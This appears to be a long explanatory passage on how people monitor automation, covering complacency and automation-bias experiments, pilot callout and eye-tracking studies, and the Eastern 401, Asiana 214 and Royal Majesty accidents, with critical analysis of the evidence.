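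The 1992 results fit this idea well. Constant automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block for one group and 9 for another, leaving two or seven for the person. The share people detected did not differ significantly between the two groups, even though one group faced more than three times as many failures. Each group probably had only about six people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automated routine off. People used to constant automation then caught more malfunctions than before, but they still did worse than people used to variable automation.

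The researchers told all participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges would be automated. They also told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they must catch what it missed. The instruction to focus on the other tasks may explain some of the neglect of the gauges, but it can't explain the gap between constant and variable automation, since both groups received the same instructions.

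### Rarer failures and a better view

Real autopilots fail far less often than twice in ten minutes. To make the task more realistic, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once, either early or late in a 30-minute session. One missed failure is little evidence about any one person, so they compared how many people in each group noticed it. Fewer people did when the failure came late. This pattern resembles the vigilance decrement, but it may also have another cause, because each minute without a failure is evidence that the automation works.

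In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people missed the failures because the gauges were off to one side. They moved the gauges to the middle of the screen, close to where people were already looking. Detection under constant automation remained poor, which suggests that people can fail to check a display even when it is right in front of them.

Later experiments cast doubt on the 1992 finding that the level of reliability made no difference. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) used automation that failed much less often, and people became worse at detecting its failures as it became more reliable. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 people without pilot training either 30 or 60 minutes of practice with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. They found greater complacency when reliability was constant and high. Their study is more informative on this point than the 1992 experiment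 because it had five times as many people.

Pilots also have this problem. Gawron cites a 1996 summary by Parasuraman and three colleagues of experiments with the same kind of simulation. People detected about 70% of engine malfunctions when they did all the monitoring themselves, but fewer than 40% when automation was supposed to be handling it. Pilots working with the automation detected fewer than 60%.

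### How often should a person look?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that these experiments don't prove complacency. Someone with three tasks can't look at everything at once, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To call someone complacent, a researcher has to know how often they should have looked and show that they looked less often.

A malfunction on the gauges described above lasts ten seconds, so a person who looks at them every 30 seconds, and recognises every malfunction they see, will catch one in three. That happens to be the detection rate under constant automation in the 1993 experiment. To catch every malfunction, the person would have to look every ten seconds, or 60 times in ten minutes.

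If a person catches every malfunction the automation leaves by looking at the gauges 60 times, each catch takes 30 looks when there are two malfunctions and about nine when there are seven. Each look takes their eyes off the tracking task. Suppose that missing a malfunction is as bad as the tracking errors caused by 20 looks. Checking the gauges is then worthwhile when the automation leaves seven malfunctions, but not when it leaves two. A person who ignored the gauges in the second case would miss both malfunctions and still be making the best use of their time.

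The 1992 experiment did not specify how much each task mattered relative to the others. The researchers asked people to attend equally to all three tasks during training, then told them to focus on two, and missing a malfunction had no consequences. A low detection rate alone therefore cannot show that people looked too rarely.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard by assigning costs to how people divide their attention. In this model, the best pattern of checking is the same however reliable the automation is. (The same is true in the example above if a miss is more than 30 times as bad as a look, because checking every ten seconds is then worthwhile in both cases.) When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than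 they could have. But they became more efficient over time. If growing trust had been making them complacent, they should have become less efficient.

The 1992 experiment partly answers Moray and Inagaki. People with variable automation caught far more failures, yet their tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse than anyone else's. This suggests that people with constant automation could also have checked the gauges more effectively without doing visibly worse at the other tasks. That is decent evidence that they checked too little, even without a formula for the ideal amount. The evidence would be stronger with larger groups, since slightly worse performance on the other tasks could easily have gone unnoticed.

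Other researchers responded by measuring how much people checked the automation. In a 2005 study by Metzger and Parasuraman, air traffic controllers worked with an aid that failed to point out a conflict. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a simulated process plant in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. They knew which readings a person would have to inspect to confirm each diagnosis, so they could count how many the person skipped. People generally inspected fewer readings than they needed to, but those who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training inspected more than those who had not.

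This improves on inferring complacency from misses, but it doesn't fully meet Moray and Inagaki's objection. The plant experiment compares people with someone who verifies everything, and a busy operator with a good aid may be right not to verify everything.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a more hostile objection in *Human factors and folk models*. They think that "complacency" belongs to folk psychology, the everyday vocabulary of mental states, and that researchers who use it replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into parts they can measure. They add that such explanations can't be proved wrong, and that people stretch them to situations they were never meant for.

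Saying that a pilot missed a failure because he was complacent is circular if the only evidence of his complacency is that he missed the failure. NASA's incident reporting system once defined complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", which attributes a lapse of attention to a mood that nobody observed. An investigator can apply this explanation to any accident, and it gives a designer nothing to change except the pilot's character.

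Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to study characteristics of performance instead of uncertain states of mind. They still criticise their own field, most recently in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024).

Parasuraman and two colleagues defended several of the field's concepts against this criticism, arguing that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation can be measured and are supported by a large body of experiments. For complacency in particular, the best defence is that the experiments don't depend on people being self-satisfied. Varying the consistency of the automation changed the share of failures that people caught, and both can be observed. The result could have gone the other way, so the experiments could have refuted at least this version of the idea.

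*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the operator's mood. It simulates the operator as a network of simple connected units, and it accounts for the basic complacency effect, the influence of task complexity, and the benefits of variable reliability and of occasionally giving control back to the operator. Reproducing known results doesn't prove that the model is right about how people work, but it does show that ordinary learning could produce the pattern in a person who is neither smug nor lazy.

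Dekker and Hollnagel seem right about "complacency" as accident investigators often use the word. Their objection is weaker if complacency just means too little checking, because that describes behaviour. This definition also leaves open why people check too little, which is what the debate should be about.

### Following the machine's advice

Complacency is a failure to check the automation. Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of looking for information oneself, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid did not prompt them. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's recommendation even though other available evidence shows that it is wrong.

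Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid responded correctly to about 97% of events, while people with it responded correctly to only about 59% of the events it failed to flag. People with the aid also often followed its advice when it was wrong, even though the instruments on their screens contradicted it.

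In a shipping experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), how much people contributed to a system's advice seems to have mattered. Thirty maritime students had to deal with disturbances on a simulated ship. One system asked them to enter values from the affected equipment before it gave a diagnosis, and another diagnosed the problem by itself. Both gave the same advice, yet students took more incorrect actions with the fully automatic version. When the researchers removed the support, students who had entered the values themselves approached problems in a more structured way.

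*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people distribute their attention. It concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. It also finds that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The process-plant experiment suggests a qualification to this last finding, since first-hand experience of failures did make people check more.

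Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with recommendations from a large language model. All the doctors had taken a course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73%, against about 85% for those who got correct recommendations. The training did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial can't show how much it helped because every doctor had taken the course.

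### How much to automate

If passive monitoring is the problem, designers might do better to automate less. In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues (2014) found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as everything worked. But it also left people with a poorer understanding of the situation, and they performed worse once the automation failed.

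The harm was most likely to appear when the automation went from helping a person analyse information to choosing what to do. For example, a system that picks the turn to keep two aircraft apart is riskier than a display that predicts where they will be in five minutes, because the person using it no longer has to work out the answer and can lose track of the reasons for it.

Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. They disagree about whether it holds outside the laboratory. In 2020 Jamieson and Skraaning reported not finding it among experienced operators in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that those experiments had not tested the effect properly. Operators who have known a plant for years may well lose less when the automation fails than students who learned a task that morning,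 but that advantage would have to last through years of monitoring.

### Making the automation worse, or handing the task back

Variable reliability raised people's detection of malfunctions so much that it looks like a remedy. By rough arithmetic, automation that catches 88% of malfunctions and a person who catches 33% of the rest together catch about 92%. Automation that alternates between 88% and 56% catches only 72% on average, but with a person who catches 82% of the rest, the total is about 95%.

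These results don't justify making a good autopilot less reliable. If the automation catches 99% of malfunctions, it and the person together catch at least 99%, even if the person is inattentive. Degrading the automation to 72% would lower the combined rate to about 95%, even if the person then caught 82% of what it missed. A safer way to improve the person's detection would be to add simulated failures, as in baggage screening, so that the person sees failures more often than the real system produces them.

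Giving the task back to the person for a while is another way to break the routine. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave participants the familiar combination of tracking, fuel and automated gauges over three 30-minute sessions. Everyone detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only the members who had monitored poorly did this. Both groups then caught significantly more failures than before. People whose gauges stayed automated throughout did not show this improvement.

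The result fits Kessel and Wickens's earlier finding, since ten minutes of doing the job renews a person's knowledge of what the gauges should look like. It may also remind them to check the gauges. The experiment can't separate these two effects, though the difference may not matter to a designer.

The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues also describes an experiment on whether switching between automated and manual control itself impairs performance, for instance by making people fumble when they take over. Six people worked without automation for comparison. The other eighteen went through a cycle of ten minutes by hand, ten minutes with one task automated and ten minutes by hand again, four times over. Their performance after each return to manual control was not significantly worse than before the automated period. While a task was automated, though, they reported only half of the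 deliberately introduced deviations in tracking and a quarter of those in fuel management.

Ten minutes is a short time to be out of practice, and the researchers warned that the difficulties of returning to manual control might be different after long periods of automation, which is how most people use it. Timing also matters, because an experimenter can choose a quiet moment to hand back the gauges, whereas an aircraft's automation usually disengages when something has gone wrong and the crew is already busy.

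## Airline pilots watching a descent

On the night of 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 was approaching Miami when the green light that would confirm the nose wheel was down and locked did not come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and started looking for the fault. The first officer took out the light's lens, which jammed when he tried to put it back, according to *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The captain sent the second officer below the flight deck to check the wheel by eye.

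Meanwhile the aircraft was descending. When it had dropped 250 feet, a half-second chime sounded in the cockpit, but nobody mentioned it or corrected the descent. A Miami controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar display. Stray readings were common, so he didn't think the flight was in danger and only asked how things were coming along. The crew said they would like to turn back. Moments before the aircraft hit the Everglades, the first officer asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors died later. The light had failed because its bulb burned out.

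The NTSB blamed the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a summary by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, adds that the autopilot had disconnected by accident and that the crew had divided its duties badly.

A similar warning worked on a DC-9 whose captain's 2007 report appears in AeroSafety World (2008). While cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe, the first officer knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into climb. Light turbulence masked the slow climb until the altitude alerter sounded, also at 250 feet off altitude. The first officer then took the aircraft back down. That crew apparently had no other problem.

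After the Everglades crash, airlines gave the two pilots separate roles (Casner and Schooler, 2015, *Vigilance impossible*). The pilot flying is responsible for the controls, while the pilot monitoring watches for problems and sometimes helps the other pilot. Airlines also required the pilot monitoring to make callouts as the aircraft approached or left an assigned altitude. Callouts are set phrases that a crew member must speak when a given value or event appears.

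On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit a seawall at San Francisco airport, and three passengers died. The Boeing 777 had four pilots in the cockpit and an airspeed display in plain view. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, the NTSB found that the pilot flying had unintentionally switched off the automatic control of airspeed and that the crew had not monitored the speed adequately. According to early NTSB findings in AeroInside's *Asiana B772 at San Francisco on Jul 6th 2013*, someone called for speed only seven seconds before impact, and someone called for the crew to abandon the landing 1.5 seconds before impact.

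### Nine callouts per pilot

Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and Jonathan Schooler, who studies mind wandering, studied how often experienced pilots miss things during routine monitoring. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator of the kind airlines use for training. Each pilot monitored two arrivals and one approach, which lasted an average of 16.5 minutes. The pilot in the other seat worked for the experimenters and followed requests, but did not volunteer help as a real colleague would.

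Casner and Schooler recorded whether the monitoring pilots made the required altitude callouts. Pilots make these callouts on every flight, and airline training departments treat them as a sign of how well a pilot monitors in general. About every two minutes, an experimenter sitting behind the pilots asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

Each of the 16 pilots had nine callouts to make. The experimenters lost two observations, and the pilots missed 35 of the remaining 142 callouts, or 25%. The misses did not come from a few poor monitors, since only one pilot made all nine callouts. If every pilot had a 75% chance of making each callout, the chance of making all nine would be 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%, so about one of the 16 would make them all.

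Berman and Dismukes concluded in *Designing a Better Error Trap* (2010) that checklists and monitoring are less effective than people generally assume. Their article, published by the Flight Safety Foundation, draws on observations of 60 airline flights.

### Interruptions

Monitoring pilots have other work to do. When Casner and Schooler probed their thoughts, the pilots were talking to someone or operating equipment 22% of the time. They made 82% of the callouts due while they were only monitoring (93 of 113), but 42% of those due while they were doing something else (11 of 26).

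The pilots don't seem to have saved their other tasks for moments when no callout was due. They were busy with those tasks at 19% of callouts, close to the overall rate of 22%. They may not have had much choice, since a controller who calls on the radio expects an answer. They may also have overestimated their ability to do two things at once.

*Monitoring Matters* (2013), guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describes a Boeing 737 whose automatic throttle disconnected during a landing approach at Bournemouth, England, in 2007. A red light flashed for a minute without either pilot noticing. The aircraft was supposed to be slowing down, so its falling speed looked normal at first. The monitoring pilot had to adjust a lamp to check the speed before extending the flaps, and then went through the landing checklist. When he put the checklist away, the aircraft was ten knots too slow.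 He called "speed", took control and applied full power, but the nose rose to 44 degrees and the aircraft stalled before the crew recovered.

Interruptions explain at most about ten of the 35 missed callouts in the simulator. Busy pilots missed 15 of 26 callouts, and would have missed about five if they had missed them as rarely as the other pilots. The remaining 20 misses happened when the pilots were not visibly doing anything else.

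The study also can't prove that the interruptions caused even those ten, because a complicated stretch of flight can both bring more radio calls and make the altitudes harder to follow. Casner and Schooler could have separated these effects by having their simulated air traffic controller make calls at random times, including some just as a callout was due.

### What pilots were thinking about

The monitoring pilots reported off-task thoughts at 114 of 318 probes (36%). The rate was 10% when they were busy with another task and 43% when they weren't.

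Casner and Schooler also had the same pilots take the role of pilot flying, to test whether the role itself made a difference. With the highest level of automation, both pilots mostly watch the autopilot. Yet pilots reported off-task thoughts at 41% of probes when they were monitoring and 21% when they were flying. The time they spent on other tasks did not differ significantly between the roles. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots feel less involved in the flight when assigned to monitor.

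The size of this difference is uncertain. The 41% comes from 41 of 101 probes, but elsewhere the paper gives 34 of 102 for what appears to be the same condition. That would be 33%, which would reduce the difference from 20 percentage points to 12.

The monitoring pilots reported off-task thoughts at about a third of probes, whether they watched the other pilot fly by hand or use the autopilot, so automation was not what made their minds wander. This doesn't fit UC Santa Barbara's press release, *Mission Impossible?*, which presents the study as evidence that humans may be inherently bad at watching computers work.

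### Why daydreaming went with success on the approach

Casner and Schooler checked whether off-task thoughts led to missed callouts by looking at pilots' answers to the probes just before and just after each callout was due. They had not asked about thoughts at that moment because the question might have reminded the pilot to make the callout. Only the later answers predicted whether the pilot had made the callout, and that relationship reversed between the two phases of flight.

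The table shows how many callouts the pilots made in each phase. Its last two rows appear to exclude callouts that came due while the pilot was busy, because the paper's counts add up only without them.

| What the pilot was doing | Arrival | Approach | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy with another task | 6 of 16 (38%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Not visibly busy, off-task at the next probe | 15 of 22 (68%) | 12 of 13 (92%) | 27 of 35 (77%) |
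| Not visibly busy, on-task at the next probe | 53 of 58 (91%) | 16 of 23 (70%) | 69 of 81 (85%) |

During the arrival, pilots who reported off-task thoughts at the next probe had missed more callouts. During the approach, they had missed fewer.

Casner and Schooler attribute the reversal to when pilots had time to let their minds wander. An arrival follows a published series of altitudes, so a pilot who has called out one altitude must immediately start watching for the next. Only 31% of the arrival probes came when no callout was pending. On an approach, the controller assigns altitudes one at a time, so after calling one out, the pilot has nothing to call out until the next instruction. About 74% of the approach probes came during these breaks (the paper prints 84%, but its counts are 81 of 110).

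On the approach, a pilot could make a callout and safely think about something else before the next instruction. Of the 38 off-task thoughts pilots reported in this phase, 32 came during a break. Pilots' minds also wandered on the arrival, although there were few moments when this was safe.

The explanation is plausible, but pilots only loosely confined their daydreaming to breaks. Over both phases, they reported off-task thoughts at 43% of probes during breaks and 31% when a callout was pending. The reversal also depends on small numbers, because on the approach only one of the 13 pilots' callouts followed by off-task thoughts was a miss.

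A thought that a pilot reports after missing a callout may have begun after the miss, so it may not have caused the miss. Answers to the earlier probe would have been better evidence of a cause, but they didn't predict misses. Casner and Schooler suggest that being questioned may have reminded pilots of the coming callout. That could be true, but the study still has no direct evidence that a pilot's mind was elsewhere when a callout came due.

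### No decline in 16 minutes

Pilots did about as well on the third callout of a flight segment as on the first. They were at least as likely to report off-task thoughts at the start of the segment, before the aircraft began to descend, as later on.

The pilots showed no decline in vigilance, even though their watches averaged 16.5 minutes and most of the decline in laboratory vigilance tasks occurs in the first 15. Casner and Schooler think radio calls and other tasks prevented a decline by repeatedly interrupting the pilots, who could seldom sit and stare for more than a few minutes. Experience may also have mattered, because airline pilots already know how often a descent requires attention and can start daydreaming at once.

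The study could also easily have missed a modest decline, such as ten percentage points, because it had only 47 or 48 observations at each of the three points. Results from a 16-minute descent also provide little evidence about the hours of cruising before it on a long flight, when much less happens.

### Do diligence, distraction and daydreaming all fail?

Casner and Schooler conclude that monitoring "may offer few paths to success". In their view, people who watch diligently become exhausted, those who do other tasks become distracted, and those who let their minds wander miss things too. In the press release, Casner called monitoring "a job for a robot, not a human being".

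The study contains almost no evidence that diligent monitoring itself leads to misses. It included no long, uninterrupted watch, and Casner and Schooler attributed none of the 35 misses to exhaustion. Their argument that diligence exhausts people comes from laboratory experiments. In the simulator, the pilots who came closest to diligent monitoring, those who were not visibly busy and reported thinking about the flight, did best. They made 85% of their callouts, and 91% on the arrival.

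But these pilots still missed 12 callouts, the same number that Casner and Schooler left unexplained after attributing nine misses to other tasks, eight to off-task thoughts and six to both. Some of the pilots in those 12 cases may have been doing mental arithmetic or planning ahead, which an observer can't see. Others may have daydreamed briefly between probes. Some may have been watching a different instrument, since "thinking about the flight" covers much more than watching the altitude.

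The 23 "explained" misses merely occurred near another task or an off-task thought, and pilots often made their callouts under the same conditions. Of the 35 callouts in the table followed by off-task thoughts, pilots made 27 and missed eight. They would have missed about five at the rate of pilots who reported thinking about the flight, so daydreaming can explain far fewer misses than the paper's count suggests. The evidence is strongest for distraction, then for daydreaming on the arrival, and weakest for diligence.

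A missed callout also doesn't prove that the pilot failed to notice the altitude. The pilot has to see the number, remember that it requires a callout and say the words. A pilot who is answering the radio may see the altitude but forget to speak, or decide not to interrupt the controller. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found that about 6% of 1,299 sampled aviation incident reports described memory failures by pilots. They thought such failures reflected the normal workings of memory in familiar routines, not a lack of expertise.

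The callouts also came due during normal flight. A pilot who forgets to announce a correct altitude might still notice an aircraft descending through it, and someone can recite an altitude out of habit without thinking about whether it is right. The 25% miss rate is therefore good evidence that experienced pilots often fail to do a routine monitoring task, but it doesn't measure how often they would miss a real failure.

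### Looking without understanding

In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study of where pilots looked and how they handled automation that behaved unexpectedly. Twenty experienced 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a camera system tracked their eyes. According to *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), the events that the researchers built into the flight included displaying false information about what the autopilot and automatic throttle were doing, and removing the indicator that guides the aircraft down to the runway during the landing approach.

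An autopilot has many modes, and small text labels show which are active. The pilots looked at these labels far less than at basic information such as speed and altitude. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed changes the automation made by itself.

Before the descent, the researchers put the autopilot into a mode called VNAV ALT, which would keep the aircraft at its cruising altitude past the planned descent point. The pilots needed to restore another mode, VNAV PTH. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots did so in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing about it, and the remaining seven apparently never looked at it. Many pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend and didn't understand why.

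Looking more often might have helped the seven, but probably not the nine, who had already seen the label. They may have read it without taking in which mode it named, or they may not have known what the mode would do. Not knowing what the mode would do is a gap in training, or a sign that the automation is too complicated. GBH (2014) reports that the acting chairman of the NTSB similarly said the Asiana crew had "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand".

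An eye tracker can't always show whether a pilot has taken in the information on a display. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot may look at a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to a complicated radio message. People can also overlook something in plain view because they are concentrating on something else. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half the people who were following part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Pilots can also pick up movement from the corner of an eye, so they may have taken in information from a display they never looked at directly.

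For this reason, Mumaw and Billman think a pilot's actions may be the best test of awareness. A pilot who corrects the mode has very likely seen and understood it. The callout study recorded actions but not where pilots looked, so it couldn't show whether a pilot who missed a callout had seen the altitude. The eye-tracking study recorded both, so it could separate pilots who didn't look from those who looked and did nothing.

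Besides missing callouts, pilots can miss the physical effects of a wrong mode. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), an experimenter secretly triggered a different descent mode during a simulated approach, and the aircraft descended too steeply. Ten of 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had moved significantly off its intended path.

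### A second pair of eyes

Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit partly so that one can catch what the other misses. If each pilot independently missed a quarter of all signals, only one signal in 16 would be missed by both. But if they tend to look at the same displays at the same time, they will miss the same signals more often than that.

In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. When flying pilots looked less at the main flight display and more at the navigation display, monitoring pilots did the same instead of covering for them. Jarvis suggests that some accidents attributed to inadequate monitoring may instead result from both pilots monitoring the same things.

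An airline could tell the monitoring pilot to keep watching the main flight display whenever the other pilot turns to navigation. Adding more people without dividing the work may achieve much less. If four pilots each missed a quarter of signals independently, all four would miss the same signal only once in 256 times. But none of the four pilots on Asiana 214 reacted to the falling speed in time. The accident shows that four people in a cockpit are not necessarily four independent checks, though one accident can't show whether they were all looking elsewhere.

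## The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Displays, like pilots, can look like independent checks without being independent. On the night of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The weather was clear, and nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. (Miles at sea are nautical miles of 1.85 kilometres, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour.)

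### A loose cable

The ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June. The navigator had tested his equipment and found it in "perfect" condition. At about 12:30 he compared the positions from two receivers, one using GPS satellites and the other using Loran-C, a system of radio transmitters on land. The two positions agreed to within about a mile, which was normal so far from the American coast.

At 12:52 the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal. The signal came back briefly at 13:09 and was gone for good by 13:12. The antenna cable, which lay unsecured on the roof of the bridge, had separated from its connection at the antenna. Somebody may have tripped over it, but the investigators couldn't establish that.

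Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, the compass heading and the speed log. This calculation leaves out the sideways push of wind and current.

The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm. From then on, its 3-by-3.5-inch screen showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that it had no satellite solution. According to *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002), these letters were about one-sixth the size of the latitude and longitude, which looked the same as before. The receiver was at the chart table, behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. It had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one.

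The main console, where the officer on watch usually sat, showed no change. The receiver flagged its data as invalid, but STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to read the flag. The company's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or a position that never changed. Instead, the Raytheon receiver kept sending new, plausible positions labelled as GPS, and the autopilot steered by them.

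The autopilot had one more safeguard. It made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. When the GPS was working, its position was nearly exact, so the alarm would sound once the dead-reckoning error exceeded about 200 metres. After the cable failed, both positions were dead-reckoned from the same compass and speed log. They therefore had the same error, and the difference between them was zero however far off course the ship was.

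### Half a knot for 33 hours

The wind blew from the east-northeast at an average of about 16 knots during most of the passage. The NTSB estimated that such a wind could create a current of 0.32 knots, enough to carry the ship about 8 miles in a day. Between the final loss of the signal and the grounding, 33.2 hours passed:

0.32 knots × 33.2 hours ≈ 10.6 miles.

Wind pressing on the ship's tall sides probably supplied much of the rest. An error of 17 miles over the whole period works out at

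17 miles ÷ 33.2 hours ≈ 0.51 knots.

Asaf Degani, in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, also gives about half a mile per hour.

At a forward speed of 14 knots, a sideways drift of half a knot turns the ship's path by only about two degrees, and the open ocean has no landmarks to make this visible. But the wind kept pushing the same way, so the error grew. If the drift was steady, the ship was a mile off course after two hours, nearly 12 miles off by noon the next day and 14 miles off by 17:00.

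One record on the bridge did look wrong after the GPS signal failed. An automatic logger on the back wall, which took course and speed from the GPS receiver, recorded courses alternating between 197° and 000° and a constant speed of 12.7 knots, while the ship was heading about 336°. Investigators later used the printout to determine when the signal failed. Nothing in the officers' testimony, as the NTSB reports it, suggests that they had noticed the errors.

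### Checking the chart against the map

Every hour, the officer on watch checked the ship's position by reading the latitude and longitude from the GPS receiver and marking them on a paper chart. A radar map on the main console showed the planned route, the shipping lanes and the buoys over the radar picture. When the master visited the bridge, he looked at both the chart and the map, and both showed the ship on its planned track.

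They could hardly have disagreed, since both took their positions from the same receiver. Comparing them could reveal a plotting mistake but not an error in the receiver's position.

The radar echoes were an exception. Radar measures the distance and direction of real objects, so an officer could have discovered the error by comparing the echoes of buoys or land with their positions on the map. For most of the passage, no buoys or land were in range. When a buoy did come into range, its echo appeared where the map showed a buoy.

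### The wrong buoy

A buoy called BA marks the southern entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. At about 16:45 on 10 June, the master phoned the chief officer to ask when he expected to see it, and the chief officer said in about two and a half hours. At 18:45 an echo appeared on the radar about seven miles away, at the time, bearing and distance the chief officer expected, and on top of the map's symbol for BA. The ship passed it at about 19:20. Glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from seeing the buoy itself.

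Ten minutes later the master phoned again. The chief officer said that they had passed BA and that he had detected it on radar. He didn't mention that he had never seen it, and the master didn't ask.

The echo probably came from another buoy, AR, which marks a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of BA. By the drift calculation above, the ship was by then about 15 miles off course in roughly the same direction, so AR's echo appeared at the symbol for BA.

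The echo showed that something was there but not which buoy it was, though the match in time, bearing and distance may have felt like three confirmations. Any object at that spot would have matched all three. The buoys' lights could have identified the buoy, because BA flashed four times every 20 seconds and AR once every 2.5 seconds, but the glare might have hidden the lights too.

### The last watch

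The second officer took over at 20:00. He had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier, and the chief officer didn't explain how he had identified the buoy. Soon afterwards the second officer reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. Lützhöft and Dekker describe reducing the range as normal practice near a coast, because it makes nearby dangers easier to spot.

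The table lists the later chances to notice the error. Its distances assume a steady drift of 0.51 knots.

| Time | Evidence | Error by then | How the second officer responded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 20:30 | A lookout reported a yellow light. Then both lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes. | 16 miles | He acknowledged the reports but did nothing further. |
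| 20:42 to 20:46 | Two fishing boats tried to radio the "cruise boat", and one gave its position. | 16 miles | It is uncertain whether he heard. The position was far from where he thought he was. |
| About 21:20 | The next buoy in the lanes, BB, failed to appear. | 16 to 17 miles | He thought the radar had perhaps not picked it up. |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead. | 17 miles | He acknowledged the report but did nothing further. |

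At about 21:45 and again at about 22:00, the master asked the second officer whether he had seen the BB buoy. Both times the second officer said yes. He later testified that he had not seen it, but had checked the GPS and found the ship on track. The master therefore thought a sighting had confirmed the GPS position, but the second officer's answers were based only on the GPS.

At 22:20 the ship veered to the left, then sharply to the right. The second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar, set to a 12-mile range, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered the helmsman to turn hard right, but the ship grounded at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond.

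Some invented odds show how much the wrong buoy could mislead the officers. Suppose that before it appeared, the odds of a large position error were 1 to 1,000, and that an unrelated echo would land on the BA symbol in only one of 50 such errors. The echo then lowers the odds to about 1 to 50,000. Suppose also that the red lights, the missing buoy and the white water were each 20 times more likely if the ship was off course. If the three cues are independent, they multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, which raises them to about 1 to 6, a 14% chance that the ship is off course. Without the mistaken buoy, the same cues would have given odds of 8 to 1 in favour of an error.

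Even a 14% chance of being among the shoals would justify walking to the chart table. But an officer who explains away each cue before the next one arrives never combines them. With the same numbers, a single cue would give odds of only 1 to 2,500 that the ship was among the shoals.

### Over-reliance or poor design?

The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance on automation first among the probable causes. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. In its view, the officers had monitored the GPS receiver poorly throughout the voyage.

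Lützhöft and Dekker retell the voyage from the crew's point of view. (Dekker later co-wrote the criticism of "complacency" as folk psychology.) They object that the NTSB cites research showing people are poor monitors of automation, yet faults these officers for monitoring poorly. They distinguish information that was available from information people could observe in practice. The letters "DR" were on the screen for more than a day, but an officer who went to the receiver was looking for a latitude and longitude, which it also displayed.

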